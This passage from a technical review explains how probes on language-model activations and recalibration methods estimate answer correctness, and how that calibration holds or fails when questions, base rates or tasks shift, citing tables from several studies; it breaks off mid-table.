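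2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Qwen3-14B was right 73.5% of the time and Ministral-3-8B 66.5%.
3. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. They had compared seven positions, including the first and last tokens of the answer itself, and this one was always close to the best.
4. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer and for each of eleven strengths of the penalty on large weights. They did this both for the vector that the layers keep updating and for the update that one part of each layer adds to it.
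5. They chose among these settings on other TriviaQA questions, then tested the chosen probe on questions that had played no part in fitting or choosing.

The chosen layers were the 24th of 40 in Qwen3-14B and the 20th of 34 in Ministral-3-8B, both about 60% of the way through.

A probe can fit chance patterns far more easily than a recalibration map can. An activation of Qwen3-14B contains 5,120 numbers, so its probe has 5,121 parameters, compared with two for Platt scaling. Xi and colleagues fitted the probe on 9,987 answers. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that, with this many weights and examples, some linear rule could almost certainly separate "right" from "wrong" perfectly even if the labels were coin flips. The log loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, and every training answer would get a probability near 0 or 1. The penalty prevents this, and the test shows whether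 the penalty was strong enough. The test needs new questions, not only new answers, because answers to the same question have similar activations.

The settings also affect calibration on unfamiliar questions. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues took the 40 settings that did almost equally well on the TriviaQA validation questions and tested them on three other question sets. The worst gave ECEs of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13, compared with 0.01, 0.08 and 0.08 for the chosen probe.

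### What the labels make the probability mean

Probes that look alike can give probabilities of different things. Researchers commonly use three kinds of label:

- *This answer is right.* The label is the grade of one response, and the activation comes from a point after the model has reasoned or answered. Xi and colleagues' probes belong here.
- *I can answer this question.* The activation comes from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The label is the grade of a later answer, or the share of many answers that are right. This is the quantity that Kadavath and colleagues called P(IK).
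- *This statement is true.* The researcher supplies statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and labels them true or false. The model does not have to answer anything, and the researcher's choice of statements sets the base rate.

A formula from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, shows how a probability about a question differs from a probability about an answer. Let μ be the share of the model's answers to a question that are right, and let Y be 1 or 0 for a single answer. A score s that depends only on the question has an expected squared error of

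E[(s − Y)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the best question score is 0.6, but its expected Brier score on single answers is still 0.24. An ideal answer score would have a Brier score of zero, because it would be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Yang and colleagues therefore compare question scores with μ, the model's rate of correct answers, which they estimate from 100 answers per question, so that a perfect question score has an error of zero.

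### Why log loss favours calibration

If a probe gives the same probability p to a group of answers, its log loss on them is lowest when p equals the share that are right, because log loss is strictly proper. Fitting the probe therefore pushes p towards that share. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason a probe's output can serve as a confidence estimate without recalibration.

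But a linear probe cannot choose p separately for every activation, so what fitting achieves is weaker. Setting the derivatives of the penalised log loss to zero gives two conditions on the training answers:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢⱼ = −2αwⱼ for every entry j of the activation

The condition on the sum makes the probe's average probability equal to the share of right answers, if the penalty excludes the constant b. The condition on each entry makes the probe's errors nearly uncorrelated with that entry when α is small. Together, these conditions rule out many simple mistakes, but they don't guarantee that 70% of the answers assigned a probability of 0.7 are right, and they may not hold on new questions.

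Other ways of finding a direction in the activations do not aim at frequencies at all. A support vector machine (SVM) uses labels y of +1 and −1 and penalises a score s by max(0, 1 − ys). For answers that are right with frequency a, the expected penalty between s = −1 and s = 1 is

1 + (1 − 2a)s

When an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, an SVM's expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1. The ideal score is therefore the same for answers that are right 60% of the time as for answers that are right 99% of the time.

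The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of wrong answers from that of right answers and uses the result as w. Doubling every activation would also double w, so the score w·h would quadruple even though the answers were the same. Applying the logistic function to such a score, or to an SVM's, gives a number between 0 and 1 that need not match how often such answers are right. Platt designed his scaling method for SVMs, but it can turn either kind of score into a usable probability.

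Some researchers fit probes with ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Squared error also rewards outputs that match frequencies, but a linear function can return values below 0 or above 1. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted such probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly. They describe the information in Qwen2.5 7B's activations as well calibrated, citing a correlation of 0.80 between the probe's score and accuracy. But scores can correlate perfectly with accuracy without matching it, as scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 do with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is good evidence that the score ranks questions well, but not that it is calibrated.

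### Two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions

Xi and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten responses per question. The sets were TriviaQA, the source of the training questions; EntityQuestions, which covers facts about particular people, places and things; NQ-open, which contains real search queries; and SimpleQA Verified, which contains hard factual questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. Its last column shows the Brier score from giving every response the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

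| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, probe | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.197 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.416 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.532 | 0.076 | 0.061 |

The EntityQuestions result is the most impressive. The model's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower there than on TriviaQA, but the probe's ECE did not rise, so the probe cannot just have been outputting the base rate of its training questions.

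On SimpleQA, the probe was far better than stated confidence but still overconfident. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.95 on TriviaQA. Someone who knew that the model gets 7% of such questions right would have had a lower Brier score by assigning every answer a probability of 0.07 than by using the probe.

Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe. On NQ-open, the figures were 0.513 and 0.106. The probe had the better ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on all four sets. A small neural network trained on the same activations did not consistently improve on the linear probe, so restricting the probe to linear functions seems not to have hurt performance much.

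The average probability of the answer tokens was much worse calibrated. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.251, close to the model's error rate of 27%, as one would expect of a score that is almost always near 1. The probe used an activation from halfway through the model, at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probability of the answer's first token. That activation carried information about correctness that the answer probabilities barely showed. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the final tokens merely repeat the conclusion of the reasoning.

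### Knowing the question and knowing the answer

A score can have a high AUROC without any comparison between answers to the same question. For example, if a model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, a score that identifies the easy half has an AUROC of 1.

Xi and colleagues checked how much of their probes' success was of this kind. For questions with both right and wrong answers among the ten responses, they measured how often the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. For Qwen3-14B, this within-question AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.95 overall, and 0.59 on NQ-open, compared with 0.83. Pooled over all four sets, it was 0.65.

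The probes were therefore little help in choosing an answer. When Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the response with the highest probe score was right for 77.8% of the questions, and the most common answer was right for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 responses was right for 87.9% of the questions. On NQ-open, the probe's choice was right less often (45.8%) than the most common answer (49.2%).

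The probe's output is thus closer to a probability that the model can answer the question, even though the training labels were about particular answers. This does not make the probe less calibrated over a typical set of responses. But it will often give similar probabilities to two conflicting answers to the same question, so it can't be relied on to show which is right.

A probe showed a related weakness on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues fitted a new probe for Qwen3-14B on MMLU and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. The probe's ECE was 0.030, compared with 0.085 for stated confidence. However, the probe's average probability was still 0.67 on questions where the model's majority answer was the same wrong option in every order, compared with 0.91 where it was the same right option.

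The probe's average score of 0.67 on answers that are nearly all wrong shows that it discriminates poorly between firm knowledge and firm misconceptions. The average does not by itself prove miscalibration, since Xi and colleagues selected these questions partly because the answers were wrong, and even a perfectly calibrated probe gives some wrong answers a score of 0.9. A user without the answer key cannot pick out these questions, and the score does not indicate that a misconception is involved.

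### A failed probability scale

Xi and colleagues also applied the Qwen3-14B probe fitted on TriviaQA, without refitting, to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The probe had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.864 against 0.638), but a worse ECE (0.398 against 0.045) and Brier score (0.236 against 0.052). Stated confidence did well on these two measures largely because the model answered 94% of the problems correctly, so high confidence was nearly always justified.

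Xi and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in the model's accuracy, which was 73% on TriviaQA and 94% on the mathematics, but this can only be part of the explanation. With an accuracy of 94.4%, an ECE of 0.398 is possible only if the probe's average probability was between 0.55 and 0.66. That is lower than its average on TriviaQA, whereas a larger share of right answers alone would have raised the average. The activations must therefore have moved in a direction that the probe associates with mistakes, while largely keeping their order along it.

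Adding a constant to every log-odds would correct this kind of shift without changing the AUROC, but choosing the constant requires labelled mathematics problems, or at least an estimate of the model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

### Probes for forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on predictions about real events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. It receives a question, usually with five news articles, and outputs a predicted outcome, such as the court where a hearing will take place, and a probability that the prediction is correct. The test set had 302 questions, with ten forecasts for each.

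The probe and the stated probability were almost equally good at ranking the forecasts, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and those at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

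The researchers call this probe a covariance probe, and it is more complex than a plain linear probe. For every token up to the end of the reasoning, it computes two lists of 64 numbers from the activation, multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, and averages the products over the tokens. A logistic regression then takes the 4,096 averages as inputs. The researchers also tried attention probes, which take a weighted average of the activations, with learned weights that depend on the token. These discriminated well but remained overconfident, even though they were trained with the same log loss. So although log loss favours calibration, the structure of the probe and the details of training also affect how well calibrated it is.

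The gap between 0.044 and 0.093 is also less certain than it would be with 3,020 independent forecasts, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe had an ECE of 0.015 on all 10,000 responses but between 0.028 and 0.053 on random samples of 500. An ECE of 0.044 on 302 questions could therefore come from an almost perfectly calibrated score.

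The stated probabilities and the probe had nearly equal AUROCs, which suggests that the stated probabilities contained about as much information as the probe and mainly needed rescaling. Recalibrating them by lowering those above 0.5 might have closed the gap, but Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe only with the raw values.

They also fitted probes to two general-purpose models that they had not trained for forecasting. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a probe on the average activation had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.255. The probes' AUROCs were about 0.09 to 0.10 higher than those of stated confidence, but in some responses the reasoning given to the probe already contained a draft answer or probability. Without those responses, the probes' advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055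 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

### Comparisons with recalibrated scores

A probe is trained on thousands of graded answers, while raw stated confidence and raw token probabilities have not been corrected with such data. Comparing them therefore doesn't separate the effect of the information in the activations from the benefit of having labels.

Xi and colleagues' data partly separate the effect of using activations from the effect of fitting to labels. Isotonic regression, fitted on TriviaQA, reduced the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on that set from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. The probe still had a higher AUROC (0.948 against 0.825) and a lower Brier score (0.081 against 0.128). On TriviaQA, then, the labels alone were enough for a low ECE, while the activations improved discrimination. On the three other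 sets, the recalibrated stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

They also fitted a logistic regression to four simple features of each response: length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probabilities. The resulting score had an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA. Its ECE averaged 0.332 on the other datasets, so training on labels with several inputs was not enough to match the probe's robustness.

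Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with three models and seven sets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. They used three methods to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly: a linear probe at the last token of the question, the model's stated confidence, and the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it could answer. They also recalibrated the last two with isotonic regression. The table shows the squared difference between the estimate and the share of 100 answers that were right, averaged over the seven sets.

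| Model | Probe | Stated, raw | Stated, recalibrated | "Yes" token, raw | "Yes" token, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.073 | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.078 | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.072 |

The probe appears far better than raw token probabilities, but it is only modestly better than recalibrated ones for two models and no better for gpt-oss-20b. On individual sets, the probe had a lower error than the recalibrated token probability in 14 of 21 cases. For gpt-oss-20b, the better of the two versions of stated confidence beat the probe on all seven sets. One possible reason is that this model can work on a problem before it states a confidence, whereas the probe uses only the activation at the end of the question.

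Results on mathematics are similarly mixed. Sarfati and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on problems from the MATH collection, using the activation just before the final answer, and tested them on 580 responses to harder competition problems. They compared the probes with alternatives including token probabilities and stated confidence, each with and without isotonic regression. For Qwen3-8B without further training, the probe's ECE was 0.083 and the best alternative's was 0.270. For a version trained with DCPO, the method that optimises accuracy and calibration separately, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. They also report that recalibrated stated confidence could have a lower ECE than the probes on problems like the training ones.

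Other studies do not establish where the advantage comes from. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, fitted logistic probes to five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after the models answered. Compared with raw stated confidence, probes fitted after the answer reduced ECE by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. For probes fitted before the answer, the reductions were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.01.

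Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. This can make stated confidence look less well calibrated than it is in ordinary use. If a model is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9, it is calibrated, but on a selection with 65% right answers its ECE is 0.25. A probe fitted on the same selection learns the artificial base rate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a probe with Platt scaling to decide whether to accept an answer from Qwen3.5-9B or one from a group of people. When the task was to predict which response a person preferred in a conversation, the combination was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for people alone. When the task was to judge unsafe plans, the combination was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% for people alone. These figures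 measure how well the method chose between the two sources, which also depends on the people's confidence, so we can't infer from them whether the probe's probabilities were calibrated.

### Comparisons with repeated sampling

Sampling many answers gives another estimate of how likely a model is to be right, but it requires generating all of them. A probe adds almost no computation to generating one response, and Yang and colleagues' question probe works without a response.

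Xi and colleagues compared the probe's probability with the share of responses that gave the same answer on the TriviaQA test questions. The two scores were close for 58% of the questions, and both were nearly calibrated on those. For 13% of the questions, the probe's probability was much higher than the share. The model was right on 77% of these, so the share was too low by 0.38 on average, while the probe was too high by only 0.08. A share this far below the accuracy implies that the right answers were spread over several groups, probably because different wordings of the same answer were counted separately.

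The two methods ranked answers to the same question about equally well. With Qwen3-14B, the within-question AUROC was 0.65 for the probe and 0.64 for the share. With Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.64 for the probe and 0.67 for the share. Xi and colleagues did not recalibrate the shares, so recalibrating them against labels, or grouping the answers better, might reduce the probe's advantage in calibration.

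Sampling clearly predicts a model's accuracy on a question better than a probe does when someone can grade the samples. Xi and colleagues took 20 responses to each training question and used ten to predict the model's accuracy on the other ten. After they removed the noise in the target, the typical error was 0.08 when they predicted from the share of the ten that were right and 0.19 when they predicted from the average probe score. With only one response, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.24 for grading and 0.23 for the probe. Using more responses reduced the probe's error only a little, which suggests that most of it is systematic. But grading requires the right answer, and someone who has it no longer needs a credence, so this use of sampling is mainly a way to produce better labels.

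### Errors in the labels and what labels cost

A probe can only be as good as the grades it learns from. Suppose that a grader reverses a share ε of the grades at random. Among answers that are right with probability p, the share marked right is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 5% of the grades are reversed, answers that are right 99% of the time are marked right only 94% of the time, and a well-fitted probe gives them 0.94. This score would appear perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same grader. If 0.5% of the grades are reversed, a true probability of 0.999 becomes 0.994, which has little effect on the ECE but cuts the odds by a factor of about six.

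Xi and colleagues audited the grades from Qwen3-32B. In a sample of 200, people reviewed 34 cases that a text comparison had flagged as suspicious, along with ten others, and found one wrong grade. In a second audit, of 500 TriviaQA responses, reviewers changed two grades, and the probe's ECE on that sample stayed at 0.036. Random grading errors are therefore too rare to explain the probe's advantage. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors are harder to rule out, because a grader and a probe may both make mistakes on obscure names or ambiguous questions.

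The number of labels needed is a larger practical obstacle. Recalibrating one score can take as few as 50 graded answers, but for their probes Xi and colleagues used about 10,000 per model and Sarfati and colleagues nearly 12,000 per GLM model. Short factual answers are easy to grade by machine, but forecasts can be graded only once the outcome is known, and long or subjective responses may have no single correct grade. Each new model also needs a new probe, because a probe's weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on.

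The user also needs access to those activations, which commercial services do not normally provide. To work around this, Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence in Qwen3-14B's own responses with the probe's probability and trained the model's base version on the edited responses. The new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.113 on average on the other three sets, compared with 0.178 and 0.542 for the original. This training requires the model's weights, but afterwards anyone who can read the model's text can use its stated confidence.

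## Do calibrated scores stay calibrated on new kinds of questions?

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to a large set of answers, half about law and half about chemistry. The law answers are right 90% of the time and the chemistry answers 50% of the time, so 70% are right overall. The score is calibrated on this set, but it is 0.2 too low for law and 0.2 too high for chemistry. If chemistry then makes up 80% of the questions, the share of right answers falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The score is now too high overall, although the model is as accurate in each subject as before. Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score, so good calibration on one set is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

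Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case with almost the same numbers. They recalibrated a score for Qwen3-8B's answers separately for each topic. Among new answers about computer security, 87 had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 0.76 and 75% of them were right, so the score looked calibrated. But in 34 cases the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and only 50% of those were right, compared with 91% of the other 53, even though both groups had an average score of about 0.76.

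Calibration can also vary with the language of the question. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 stays calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, is overconfident in all of them.

### Calibration within many groups at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. It applies the earlier test of calibration within each kind of question to groups that may overlap. For example, one question can be about medicine, require arithmetic and be in French.

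Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. They formed groups by clustering similar questions, or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
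2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the gap between the share of right answers and the score. Square it and multiply by the share of all answers that fall in the combination.
3. Pick the combination with the largest result and shift its scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen limit.

The corrections must be repeated because correcting the scores on medical questions can disturb the scores on French ones. The process ends because, rounding aside, each shift lowers the Brier score on the labelled answers by the amount calculated in step 2. In the opening example, correcting the chemistry scores lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and correcting the law scores lowers it by another 0.02. Together, the two corrections lower it from 0.21 to 0.17.

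A combination may contain only a few labelled answers, so the basic algorithm often fits chance patterns. Detommaso and colleagues' improved version corrects larger sets, such as all scores above 0.6 within a group. It fits a curve like Platt's instead of shifting scores by a constant, and it stops when the Brier score on separate validation answers no longer falls.

They tested both versions on P(True) scores from four models with at most 13 billion parameters. Averaged over 16 subject areas of MMLU, the squared calibration error within a subject was 0.091 before recalibration, 0.041 after the basic algorithm and 0.023 after the improved one. A single Platt-type curve for all questions reduced it to 0.027. Most of the error was therefore common to all subjects, and grouping the questions reduced it little further.

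Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by whether the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. On MMLU, this improved the Brier score more than grouping by topic did. The score was 0.137 with one calibration map for all answers, 0.127 with topic groups, 0.113 with reasoning groups and 0.112 with both. Across four question sets, adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%.

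The reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even when the algorithm was not given the topics. Fedorova and colleagues recalibrated scores with a single map, then looked at answers with initial scores above 0.9 in six MMLU topics. In every topic, the recalibrated scores were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. A correction for an error that recurs across topics is more likely to work on a new topic.

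Multicalibrated scores stay calibrated under some changes in the mix of questions. If 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right in law, and 70% are right in chemistry, then 70% are right in any mixture of the two. The scores may not stay calibrated on history questions, or on new kinds of chemistry questions.

### Changes in the mix, the base rate and the meaning of a score

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which new data can differ from old data:

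- *Covariate shift*: the mix of questions changes, but a given kind of question is as likely to get a right answer as before.
- *Label shift*: the base rate of right answers changes, but right answers still look like the earlier right answers, and wrong ones like the earlier wrong ones.
- *Conditional shift*: the same kind of question, with the same score, is now more or less likely to have a right answer.

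A user can correct for covariate shift without new labels by reweighting the old labeled answers. Each answer's weight is its subject's share of the new questions divided by that subject's share of the old ones. If law falls from 50% to 20% of questions and chemistry rises from 50% to 80%, each law answer gets a weight of 0.4 and each chemistry answer 1.6. With accuracy of 0.9 in law and 0.5 in chemistry, the weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58, which matches the accuracy on the new questions. The weights must be based on the questions, because the scores are 0.7 in both subjects and stay the same when the mix changes. Every kind of new question must also occur in the old data.

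Label shift multiplies the odds that each answer is right by the same factor, so a user who knows the new base rate can correct for it. Without new labels, the user can estimate that rate by mixing the old score distributions for right and wrong answers in the proportion that best matches the new scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can correct an arbitrary conditional shift without new labels. Their proof uses two hypothetical domains with identical questions and scores. Answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same estimate for both domains, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

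Accuracy in the new domain is not enough to tell whether the scores are calibrated there. Suppose half the answers have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75. If 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are right, accuracy is 50% and the calibration error is zero. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are right, accuracy is still 50%, but every score is off by 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab also tested the corrections on data simulated from the scores of twelve judge models, which are language models that assess other models' answers. The table shows the Brier scores. Its last row gives the results for real changes of task.

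| Change | Platt scaling on old data | Corrected without new labels | Corrected with the true weights or base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Base rate | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

Reweighting helped when the researchers changed the mix of questions in a way designed to make it matter, but it did not help on real tasks. A simple classifier could almost always distinguish the old task's questions from the new task's by their wording, so there were no similar old questions to give more weight to. The base-rate correction worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.023 compared with leaving the scores alone, so the real changes were not pure label shifts.

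Incomplete labels are sometimes enough to check calibration. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to do this within groups, using a sample of answers known to be right, an unlabelled sample and the overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy in any group and score range is the overall accuracy times the share of right answers that fall there, divided by the share of all answers that fall there. Suppose overall accuracy is 60%, and medical answers with a score of about 0.9 make up 10% of right answers and 8% of all answers. Then 0.6 × 0.10/0.08 = 75% of those medical answers are right, so their scores are too high. This method works only if the known right answers are typical of all right answers.

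### Using a recalibration map on another task

In their audit of real tasks, Afrin and Shihab asked judge models to state the probability that an answer was correct. A recalibration map can be applied to these stated confidences as to any other score. The main experiment used eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and eight tasks, including grade-school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. They fitted each map on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another, for all 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task.

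| Method | Source of labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers in which it got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
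| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its constant term depends on the accuracy of the task used for fitting, as the fits to easy and hard mathematics problems showed earlier. Temperature scaling mostly moves overconfident scores towards 0.5.

That movement explains much of the improvement. The original scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get. The best method in the table lowered it only to 0.243. The judges' AUROC was 0.61, so there was little information to recover.

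Calibration fitted on another task was more likely to do harm with better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.052 on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by 0.052 and never raised it. This pattern is tentative because the samples are small and only one judge came from a leading developer.

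Temperature scaling was the safest map to transfer, but a transferred temperature can still be far from the best one for the new data. With two options, the lowest temperature that Ma and colleagues fitted would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.94, and the highest would turn it into 0.74. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, state that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others. They suggest that a single number may be too simple, that it may overfit the dataset used to choose it, or that a given model may have no temperature that works for all datasets. They therefore train the model further in a way that discourages concentrated predictions, and report better calibration on unfamiliar question sets.

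### P(IK) outside trivia

The problem appeared early in trained predictors of correctness. Kadavath and colleagues trained their classifier for P(IK), a model's chance of answering a question correctly, on TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then trained the classifier together with the whole model, using the log loss, whereas training a linear probe leaves the model unchanged.

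On new trivia questions, the larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then applied it to arithmetic, writing Python functions, GSM8K and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. They also trained a second version on every task except GSM8K. The table shows the results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
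|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest example of how the ranking can stay good when the probabilities become inaccurate. The trivia-trained version ranked the arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. It was underconfident on most of the new tasks. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always answered 0.5.

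Training on more tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on, but changed the error from underconfidence to overconfidence. A user could not have predicted the direction of the error from the trivia results.

P(IK) generalized better to changes in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but less than good hints did.

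Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measured how hard a question was. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

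### Why probes transfer or fail

Later studies found a similar limit for linear probes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations from before it answered trivia questions. The probes also predicted whether the model would correctly answer a range of other knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues report that probes generalise fairly well to new datasets in the same domain but not consistently to new domains, such as from facts to mathematics. In Xi and colleagues' test, a trivia probe kept much of its ranking ability on mathematics but lost its calibration.

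Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out what determines how well a probe works on new datasets. They measured only how well a score identifies unreliable answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small neural network on middle-layer activations scored 0.63 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 when trained on only one other question-answering dataset. The probability of the model's answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57, and the probes almost never beat it outside their training data. For long answers, nearly all the methods were close to chance on unfamiliar data.

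Linear probes trained on the new datasets still worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between activations and correctness had changed. A probe measures activations along one direction, and in a new domain right and wrong answers may differ along another. When they do, the probability that an answer with a given probe score is correct changes, which is a conditional shift.

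Some design choices made probes more robust on unfamiliar data but made little difference on familiar data. Probes on middle-layer activations scored 0.58 on the training dataset and 0.25 on a different type of task, while probes on final-layer activations scored 0.52 and −0.05. Averaging over all the response's tokens worked better than using only the last one. Linear probes could be much less robust than small neural networks, depending on the training method. Stacey and colleagues also tried a score that relies more on the answer's probability the further an example lies from the training data. For short answers, this score performed about as well as the answer's probability on unfamiliar data and slightly better on familiar data.

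Tests across datasets usually change several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) lists question style, topic, difficulty and how the wrong answers were written. Its probes for medical questions also worked on questions written by patients, but they did not transfer reliably between datasets. Even a small change in form can make probes fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found probes for true statements that failed on the negations of those statements. It also reports that other researchers improved transfer between tasks by training on more than 40 datasets.

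### Errors that the model repeats

Some wrong answers are hard to detect even on familiar questions, because the model gives them every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

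The researchers measured how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
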